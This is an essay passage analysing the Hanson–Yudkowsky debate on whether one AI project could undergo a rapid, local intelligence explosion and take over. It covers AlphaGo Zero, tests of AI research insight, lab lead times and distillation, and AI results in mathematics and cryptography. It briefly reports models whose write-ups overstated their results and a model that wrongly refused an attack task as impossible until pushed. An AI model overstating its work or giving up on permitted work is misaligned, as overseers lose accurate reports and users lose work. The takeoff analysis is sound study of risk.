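In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took three days to learn to play Go better than any human. It learned entirely by playing against itself, using four of Google's AI chips and a single neural network. Earlier versions had needed two networks and human games.

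*AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), which Yudkowsky published through his research institute, MIRI, presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that Hanson had counted on accumulated human knowledge to prevent rapid gains, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and played better without it. Hanson had also expected AI to need components from many companies, yet one laboratory had built a fairly simple system. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far beyond any human player, without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted such speed.

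Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He doubted that a few such tools could do most of the work in an economy. He thought one surprising program should no more change our estimate of how lumpy AI progress is than one large earthquake should change our estimate of how often earthquakes happen. Two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence that progress is lumpy.

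Hanson is right that Go is a narrow test. A program can play millions of games against itself because the rules are exact and every game has a winner. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started by learning from human players, and language models depend on human writing. But his earthquake comparison probably understates the evidence. Besides improving by a surprising amount, AlphaGo Zero replaced several specialized parts with one general method, and Hanson's view gave little reason to expect that change.

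Language models could be the next big advance he asked for. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of Yudkowsky's post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A very simple transformer with a lot of computing power beat many specialized programs, even without extra training for each task.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways rather than a few large ones, which sounds like Hanson's view. Others responded that the transformer was a simple idea, and that GPT-4 was mainly a larger version of GPT-3 that took a lot of engineering. But a design can be simple even if people tried thousands of things before they found it, so simplicity is poor evidence that a few insights were enough.

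Yudkowsky later wrote that general systems had needed even less architectural complexity than he had argued, and had improved surprisingly fast with more computing power. Simple designs turned out to be powerful, as he expected. But they needed far more computing power than a 2008 desktop has, so researchers made little progress through insight alone.

### Can AI have the insights itself?

The jump that Yudkowsky predicted requires an AI to understand AI research well enough to find important ideas. Three groups tested parts of this ability in 2026.

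In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent it.

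This is a good way to test for insight, because the researchers know a better method exists and the models cannot copy it. But it was only one method, and good human researchers who had not seen it might have missed it too.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents were evidently better at carrying out research than at reaching conclusions that experts would accept.

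*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models' research judgement by asking them to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60% about one time in 25. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

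Even humans often disagreed with the labels, so some of the choices may be matters of opinion. But the newer models showed no sign of better judgement here, although they are stronger in many other ways.

AI can still have new ideas, since models have helped to settle famous open problems in mathematics. But a computer can check a finished proof, while testing an idea about AI often takes an expensive training run. Researchers can afford to test only a few of these ideas, so they need good judgement to choose them.

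### Has anyone seen an insight-driven jump?

An insight-driven jump in AI would need an idea that makes a wide range of problems easier and puts results on existing hardware far ahead of the trend. For Yudkowsky's prediction to come true, an AI would also have to find the idea, and the idea would have to be about AI design. No model did this in the 2026 tests.

Among human discoveries, the transformer comes closest. Developers have used it widely, for text, speech and images. Ho and colleagues estimated that it made training about 60 times as efficient. At the average rate of progress they found for 2012 to 2023, a gain that size would take about four years, which AI Impacts would not count as a jump. But that average includes the transformer's own contribution. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted together produced only about a tenfold gain in 11 years. At that rate,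 a 60-fold gain would take about 20 years, enough for a moderate jump but not a large one.

The size of the jump also depends on when someone has the idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that works best at large scale may look unremarkable in small experiments, so researchers with limited hardware could easily overlook it. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, it could have made training about 350 times as efficient almost at once, because the hardware would already have existed. That would have been much more like the jump Yudkowsky had in mind, though companies might never have bought that many chips if they had only LSTMs to train.

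## Can an insight stay inside one project?

Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If a company had kept the idea secret, it could have been far ahead of everyone else until somebody copied or rediscovered it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how long such a lead could last than about how fast AI could improve.

Locality mattered so much to Hanson because it determines what protects everyone outside the project. If growth spreads through the whole economy, no AI becomes strong enough to ignore property rights, and insurers can make developers test their systems for potential harm. On 7 December 2008, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's fear that the winning AI in a local takeoff would need little from anyone, so only its values could stop it from treating people as raw material.

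### Why Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff

In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality*, Yudkowsky argued against a view he attributed to Hanson, that many specialized AIs would trade knowledge and improve together. He thought human abilities come from something like production lines, in which specialized parts of the brain pass work to one another. Deep Blue could beat people at chess by an inhuman method, but an AI that did biology research as people do would need most of the same production lines, and could then learn other jobs too. He compared human-level skill in only one field to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

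Yudkowsky also thought that AIs would struggle to share what they learned. Two AIs that see the same apple each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". This could happen even if they ran the same code. In 2008 AI researchers were using many incompatible designs, and nobody could buy ready-made knowledge to plug into a new program. Improvements to an AI's design would be no easier to share, since an AI can change its own code more easily than it can adapt the change for a system built differently. He conceded that general insights would be easier to share. But an AI would have to understand AI theory to use them, and he expected a takeoff to begin by that point.

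Yudkowsky thought people would lose out even if he was wrong about trade between AIs. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a brain, and neurons go through at most about 100 cycles a second. In an economy of AIs that trade improvements, people would be like a country that no one can invest in. He therefore feared a shared takeoff as well as a local one. Hanson did not, because he thought even selfish agents would find it worthwhile to keep the institutions that protect everyone's property.

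### A lead of fifty minutes

Yudkowsky used an imaginary race in *Total Nano Domination* to show how a tiny lead could become decisive. Several teams have emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people. One team finds a way to make its emulations 50% faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. Fifty minutes is nearly a year for the emulations, so this team does about eighteen months of work while each rival does twelve. If it uses the extra six months to find two more 50% speedups, its emulations will run about 3.4 times as fast as its rivals'.

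Yudkowsky used this example to show that races become less stable when a team needs less from outside, though he didn't expect this exact race to happen. A company that demonstrates a 50% better chip today still has to build a factory, which gives its rivals time to respond. The teams in the example, by contrast, do both their research and their manufacturing in-house.

He allowed for two exceptions. The teams might trade so much that most of each team's progress came from the others. Or computers might still be slow when emulations arrived, so that emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed and being first brought no special advantage.

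In a later comment, he described three ways that technology might develop:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody pulls far ahead, even if everyone keeps secrets.
- Progress is steep, so one participant comes to dominate if they keep secrets but not if they share.
- Progress contains cliffs, so that one more discovery lets its owner take over, however much everyone shared before.

Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was probably steep and that AI had cliffs. Hanson answered that people can talk themselves into seeing any technology as winner-take-all, and that Yudkowsky needed a much better argument for treating AI as an exception.

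### Why Hanson expected sharing

Hanson had written in 1999 about "dreams of autarky", futurists' visions of space colonies, factories and research groups that supply all their own needs. He argued that real groups increasingly depend on one another. He agreed that small isolated groups were becoming more capable, but said that small groups that trade were improving too and remained far ahead.

In *Shared AI Wins*, he explained why the incompatible AI designs of 2008 didn't worry him. New technologies usually start in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and later settle on a few that work. Competitors then make small changes to the standard design. Academic AI researchers wanted to write papers, so they had little reason to make their systems compatible, but commercial programmers try much harder to match standards. He thought that loners who start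 from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share improvements.

Hanson also expected information to leak, and he expected shared standards to make this easier, presumably because a trick is more useful to someone with a similar system. Developers who feared losing the race could exchange shares in one another's projects. He conceded that one group might suddenly make the last breakthrough in emulation when running emulations already cost far less than human wages, and that this group could become enormously rich.

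### How often do people find the same idea?

Even without a leak, an insight may not stay inside one project, because somebody else may have the same idea. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) reports that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 such cases in 1922, and that Robert Merton found 261 in 1961. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, considers this a serious problem for patent law. If patents should reward only inventions that nobody else in the field could have made, the United States should grant very few patents, instead of 200,000 a year.

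Lists like these don't show how common simultaneous invention is, because they leave out everything that only one person found. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy tentatively estimates that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous, and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented in the next decade. These rates may be low partly because people stop looking for something once someone else has published it. Clancy adds that independent discovery is fairly common for ideas that people know will be big, and much rarer for the rest.

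This complicates both sides of the debate. A company with one great insight, as Yudkowsky imagined, should expect rivals to find it too, because many people are looking for it. A company with hundreds of minor tricks, closer to Hanson's picture, might keep most of them for years if nobody leaked them. But an employee who changes jobs can take hundreds of them along, and rivals may find different tricks that work just as well.

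### How quickly reasoning models spread

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI did not publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that anyone could download. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing that o1 needed, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

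R1 was not yet as good as o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a set of tests where the best model of that period scores 100, and R1 was 12 points behind. DeepSeek closed the gap with a new version in May 2025. The method took four months to spread to an open model, and it took eight and a half months for an open model to match o1-preview's performance.

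Copying may explain only part of this. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on getting better answers by letting a model compute longer, so some might have built reasoning models anyway. Epoch AI also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals put much more effort into something once they know it can be done.

Older cases took about as long or longer. A few academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Copies of GPT-3 became widely accessible only in May 2022, about two years after the original. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* ranks the engineering expertise needed to train such a model as the second largest obstacle, after computing power. The ability to discover the ideas independently mattered less.

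### How far behind are the rivals?

The leading laboratories are very close in capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Google took the top score on 18 November 2025, OpenAI on 11 December, Google again on 19 February 2026 and OpenAI again on 5 March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, scored less than a point below the model OpenAI released the same day. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact order means little.

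Open-weight models and Chinese models are further behind, and many models are in both groups. The table below draws on Epoch AI's general index, the more specific tests in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 sets of tests.

| Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on a stricter criterion) | Epoch AI |
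| The same, tests that developers can see | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| The same, private tests | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber abilities, July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

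It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate for cyber abilities fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose to four months, from an average of three before October 2025. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era of language models, most recently matching Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months and GPT-5.2 in six. But they count only three eras, and they chose the models and tests for each one. They also write that they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

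The true lags are probably longer. Open models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train them harder for the public ones. Laboratories also have their best models before they release them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for one of Anthropic's 2026 models. If an open developer released its model immediately, a public lag of four months and a delay of 114 days would mean a true lag of almost eight months.

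### How ideas get out, and what keeps rivals behind

Ideas spread through publications, gossip and staff who change employers. The movement goes both ways, but the richest laboratories can attract the best people. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for living costs.

Insights can also leave a project through theft, which may not take much effort. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on the security of AI companies, claimed that anyone who wanted algorithmic secrets could go to a party in San Francisco or look through the office windows. It predicted that key breakthroughs would reach the Chinese government within one to two years. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a rival stole a method, heard about it or worked it out independently.

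In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which transfers ability without revealing how the original model acquired it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold. Distillation works less well for smaller models. R1 solved 80% of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% and one with 1.5 billion solved 29%.

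Computing power is probably the biggest barrier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for such a gap, partly because larger companies can also copy from smaller ones, especially when the smaller ones publish their models. Copying has not freed the smaller companies from doing their own research, since MiniMax and Zhipu still use more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

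A laboratory can also stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself or selling it only to selected customers. And it can keep its methods secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of a November 2026 report by the evaluator METR on Anthropic's research speed because those parts could help other developers.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead and everyone moves at the same speed. Its lead stays at three months of ordinary progress. If the leader then finds a way to work twice as fast and keeps it secret, it makes six months of ordinary progress in the three months its rivals need to reach its old position, so its lead grows to six months. The table continues the example, measuring each position in months of ordinary progress from where the rivals started.

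| Months after the speed-up | Rivals' position | Leader's position | The lead in ordinary progress | How long ago the leader was at the rivals' level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 | 15 | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 12 | 27 | 15 months | 7.5 months |

Most published estimates measure the gap in the last column. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the laggard will need to reach the leader's present level. In the example, the forward-looking gap doubles in three months while the backward-looking gap doesn't change. A leader could therefore be pulling away for some time before most published estimates show it.

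Copying limits how far a leader can get ahead. If rivals copy enough each month to close a fifth of the gap, a leader moving at twice their speed never gets more than five months ahead, because at that point copying removes one month of lead each month, which is as much as the leader gains. If the leader loses its speed advantage, a three-month lead falls to about three weeks in half a year.

The lead can grow without limit if being ahead is itself what makes the leader faster. Let G be the lead, let a be the extra speed that each month of lead provides, and let c be the share of the lead that copying removes each month. The lead then changes every month by

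(a − c) × G.

With a at 10% and c at 20%, a three-month lead shrinks to about 25 days in a year. With the same a and c at 5%, it grows to 5.4 months in a year and continues to grow. Yudkowsky expected a to be large and c close to zero, whereas Hanson expected c to be the larger of the two. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or c.)

This also leaves out the minimum time that copying takes. Even if a rival understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still have to train a model, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. That delay is short at today's pace, but a leader working ten times as fast would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in that time. The delay would be shorter if the rival also had AI that could speed up the copying.

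### Who was right about sharing?

Hanson was right about standards. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, and most language models are some kind of transformer, so an improvement that one developer finds usually helps the others. He was also right that leaks would keep competitors close. So far, a company with a new idea has typically led by months, not years.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about raw knowledge. Separately trained networks store what they learn in different forms. Developers can sometimes merge two networks that began as copies of the same one, but rarely two that they trained from scratch. Yudkowsky had written that separate minds would need a special language to share knowledge. For language models, ordinary text has been good enough, because one model can learn a great deal from what another writes.

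He was also right that there would be no world of narrow specialists, because the same general model can now write software and answer medical questions. Sharing has not put everyone on an equal footing. According to Epoch AI, every model that has topped its index since 2023 came from the United States. Ideas spread widely, but only a few companies have the computing power to make full use of them.

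None of this shows what would happen in a takeoff that lasts weeks. If a takeoff lasts years, several projects can lag by four to eight months and stay competitive, but a two-week takeoff would end before any of them could finish a training run. Hanson would answer that no project will improve that fast by itself, and no project has done so yet.

The weak point in Hanson's case is that most of today's leaks depend on people, who publish papers, talk at parties and change jobs. If AI systems did most of the research inside one company, fewer people would know the methods, and the AI systems would not leave to join a competitor. Competitors could still distill the company's best models, but only if it sold access to them. The leader could then speed up while copying slowed down. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that laboratories gained a noticeable but not yet decisive advantage from using their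 own AI for research, and expected this to change within a few years.

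## What follows from not being able to foresee what a smarter mind could do?

Estimates of how far one project can pull ahead assume that it improves in ways people already know about, such as better training methods or more chips. Yudkowsky's fifth source of sudden gain, "magic", is the possibility that a smarter mind would find ways to improve that nobody has thought of.

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky wrote that Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines or gigantic engines, and a very few about space travel or computers, but not nanotechnology. Someone in 1900 listing things that people could never do might have included turning lead into gold, which physicists managed before the century was over. Both the people who made these advances and those who failed to foresee them had human brains, so a smarter mind should surprise us more, as a gun surprises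 a wolf. Self-improvement would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it would look for quick ways to improve itself, and Yudkowsky thought it might find larger jumps in capability than he could picture.

### Vinge's unwritten story

The idea goes back to the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him on a sequel he never wrote, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried a similar story and sent it to the editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

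In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". The wall implies nothing about the speed of change, and Vinge had a separate reason for expecting it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and machines could run such simulations faster still. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky also treated the "event horizon", beyond which nobody can see, and the intelligence explosion as separate schools of thought.

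Vinge also distinguished a mind that is merely faster from one that is better. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for better minds. A human-like mind that only ran faster would surprise us much as future human engineers would.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky argued in *Expected Creative Surprises* that we can say something about a smarter mind even if we can't foresee what it will do. His example was chess, which he played about twice a year. If he could predict every move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, he could play as well as Kasparov by making the same moves. He can't, but he can still predict that Kasparov will beat him.

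He then imagined playing a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's legal moves in that position. On any given turn, his forecast of the computer's move is exactly the same as his forecast of Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer. When the computer makes a move he considered very unlikely, he assumes it has blundered, whereas he would assume Kasparov had seen something he missed.

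*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport. The visitor can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city. One commenter found this unremarkable, since anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat without knowing when the heating will come on.

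These predictions also assume that the goal is reachable. This assumption is easy to overlook in the airport example, where it is obviously true. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out that even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Kasparov would lose a chess game if he started with only a king. We expect him to win an ordinary game because he has beaten many people from the same starting position. We have no such record of an AI improving itself from human level to far beyond it, so we don't know whether it can be done. Even when we are confident that Kasparov will win, we don't know whether he will need 20 moves or 60.

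### Means, size and speed

A smarter mind could surprise us by the means it uses, the size of what it achieves or how quickly it gets there. In the eleventh century, an air conditioner would have been a surprise of the first kind. As Yudkowsky noted, people then might have cooled a house with river water, but they could not have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. They could easily have imagined the result, a cool room. Brunel's *Great Eastern* was the opposite case, an enormous ship that people could understand.

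A smarter mind's methods should surprise us almost by definition. If we could list everything a better planner might do and recognize the best option, we would plan just as well. But surprising methods are poor evidence of a smarter mind. Yudkowsky allowed that a program might be unpredictable because it searches where people rarely look, even if it is less competent than they are overall. Eurisko's spaceship fleets were surprising in this way.

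We can conclude that the AI's improvements would be surprisingly large only if we also assume that much larger improvements exist and that the AI can reach them. Concluding that they would come surprisingly fast requires the further assumption that the AI could find, test and start using them quickly.

Even when we can't foresee which methods a smarter AI would find, we can sometimes estimate the longest it should need to reach some level. Suppose that a method we know of would get it there in ten years. The AI would choose a method we can't imagine only if that method looked better, so ten years is roughly the maximum. Unknown methods should therefore move the forecast earlier. This estimate assumes that the known method works as well as we think, and we still can't tell how much time the unknown ones would save.

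### Does ignorance favour an explosion?

A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that we are poor at predicting which "impossible" feats will happen, and that cranks use the same argument to defend their ideas. Physicists have turned lead into gold, but nobody has built a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky needed only the general claim that some supposed limits will be overcome, whereas predicting an explosion requires overcoming the particular limit that now keeps improvement slow.

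Surprises can also be disappointing. Enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter, which never arrived. A smarter mind might likewise find further gains in intelligence much harder than its designers had hoped. It would also have to approve the design of any successor without knowing exactly what that successor would do (*Vinge's Principle*), so a cautious AI might want to test each new version for a long time.

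Some limits hold regardless of what anyone can imagine. Another reader thought that people making predictions in 1900 would have got some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington, who saw no hope for any theory that contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. But physical law still allows a great deal. For example, no known law forbids a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain, which could do a year's worth of human thinking in about 31 seconds.

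Experiments limit speed more tightly. The commenter luzr wrote that an AI would have to test its hypotheses, and gave the example of a particle accelerator. Others replied that people greatly overestimate how many observations a good reasoner needs. Both can be right, depending on the subject. An AI can check a mathematical result at computer speed, but it has to wait for cells to grow, however fast it thinks.

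Hanson's objection was about the people making the forecasts. On 26 November 2008, the day after Yudkowsky described "magic", Hanson wrote about psychology research which found that people think more abstractly about distant things. In one study, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to happen further in the future. Hanson inferred that we are too confident about the distant future, rely too much on theories and trends, and neglect detail. He thought this primes us to see history as a march towards a global conflict with some alien "them", though he granted that a biased belief can still be true.

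Yudkowsky answered that a bias towards one picture of the future is not evidence for its exact opposite, a peaceful world full of quirky creatures. Hanson replied that people seem to keep adding elements that fit a scenario, no matter how many it already has.

Hanson has kept to this view. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he says that people consistently give overconfident estimates about abstract, faraway things. He also told AI Impacts that useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs. This is a good objection to moving from "we can't foresee what it will do" to "it will take over within weeks". It is a weaker objection to "magic" itself, which is a reason to be less confident. The objection also applies to slow forecasts, such as Hanson's own estimate that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

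### A polynomial that looked like a miracle

Three results from July 2026 are examples of surprises from AI. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, so it can always be reversed.

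On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, in a social media post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as very casual. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it by computer the same day.

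Anyone can check by hand that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to the point (−1/4, 0, 0). Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that about 1,300 coefficients in a certain formula all have to cancel, while the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao considered it highly unlikely that anyone would find such a map by brute force.

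The surprise was mainly in the method, and it didn't last long. By the next day, Tao had set out a geometric explanation. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. With a suitable condition on the inputs, those three are never close together. One step still seemed miraculous to Tao, who had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for it. But mathematicians understood most of the construction within a day, whereas wolves never work out how guns function.

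### An attack made of familiar parts

The second result was an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

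The means here were fairly ordinary. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find such a symmetry would make an attack possible, but they hadn't established whether anyone could find one. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The case fits Hanson's view that concrete designs make foresight possible, since people knew what kind of discovery to worry about.

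The size of the gain was more surprising, though the gain was limited. The attack still takes exponentially more work as keys get longer, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that made it attractive. The speed is harder to judge because the two years of review may have involved only a few people who looked at HAWK now and then. According to the blog post, too few people have studied such problems.

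Anthropic called this an "expected result", because the standards process exists to find such weaknesses. People had already completely broken another candidate, SIKE, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop.

The third result, from the same model, was a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, in a weakened form with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. At first the model wouldn't try, claiming that no improvement was possible. It started looking for new ideas only after a researcher wrote that models give up too easily, and within about a week it had made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. So the AI itself was wrong about what was impossible. Two people then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, so checking can delay even a quick discovery.

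| Result | Means | Size | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian counterexample | Very surprising at first, largely explained within a day | Refuted an old conjecture, with no obvious practical effect | Little evidence either way |
| HAWK attack | Familiar tools, used more thoroughly | About 67 million times less work for the smallest keys | 60 hours, after two years of expert review |
| Attack on 7-round AES | A new way of matching calculations | 200 to 800 times faster, but still far from practical | About a week to find, nearly a month to check |

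The three results are weak evidence about AI in general, because they are well known for being surprising, and mathematics and cryptography suit a system that can test its ideas on a computer. None of them made the AI better at improving itself. They do show that large, surprising gains can come from methods that experts find easy to understand afterwards.

### Can the argument stand alone?

"Magic" can widen the range of outcomes that the other mechanisms allow. If someone estimates the returns to AI research and concludes that a thousandfold gain would take ten years, the possibility of unknown methods is a good reason to take two years seriously too, and perhaps thirty. But "magic" can't support a forecast of an explosion by itself, because it doesn't explain why improvements should lead to further ones or why they should come quickly. Those explanations have to come from the other mechanisms.

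The argument that we can't foresee what a smarter mind could do works best against people who dismiss a danger because they can't picture the steps. A chess novice playing Kasparov may see no threat on the board and still lose. But the argument also weakens Yudkowsky's own forecast that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively, because if we can't foresee what a smarter mind would find, we can't rule out gradual progress.

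## Which mechanism does an intelligence explosion argument need?

The mechanism an intelligence explosion argument needs depends on its conclusion. An AI could end up far beyond human ability without any of Yudkowsky's five mechanisms. A rapid gain that keeps going requires some kind of feedback, and an argument that the gain will stay in one project needs a further premise about that project's rivals.

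### Yudkowsky's argument in 2008

Yudkowsky never gave his argument as a numbered list, but *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and the posts that followed it add up to roughly this (with the mechanism for each premise in brackets):

1. Human brains are far from the limit of what a mind can do. (None)
2. Researchers will build an AI that understands AI theory well enough to redesign itself. (Insight)
3. A better design makes the AI better at finding the next improvement. (Recursion)
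4. Each improvement leads on average to more than one other, partly because some improvements bring different ones within reach. (Cycles and cascades)
5. Each round is very short, because software runs fast, the AI can take or rent more computers, and it will find shortcuts that people can't imagine. (Unforeseeable capabilities, plus a resource overhang)
6. No rival can copy the improvements in time. (None)
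7. So one AI goes from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours.

Yudkowsky did not think that access to its own code would be enough to make an AI take off. In *Hard Takeoff* he expected the discontinuity to come when the AI could do AI theory in the way that human researchers try to. Under *Sustained Strong Recursion* he commented that "most AIs won't hockey-stick", meaning that most would never take off. People still usually remember his case as an argument about recursion. A short summary that readers later attached to his post of 1 December, in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, mentions no other mechanism. It says that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when someone turns it on itself, and that progress at anything like a human scale is extremely unlikely.

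One reader of Yudkowsky's post on recursion and "magic" noticed how much this depends on insight. The reader asked for evidence that insight helps create intelligence at all, because without insight, recursion would be weak and "magic" would never start.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more cautious argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

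1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after. (None)
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. (Recursion and cycles)
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every step has the condition "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers meant disasters, deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation to go on. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he didn't conclude that anything would happen in weeks.

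The step from AI to AI+ needs only what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain doesn't qualify, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

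Chalmers saw that a weaker thesis would be enough. It need only hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence", for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities will also increase if they are correlated with programming, but they might not be, so a machine could become a superb programmer and remain bad at making peace.

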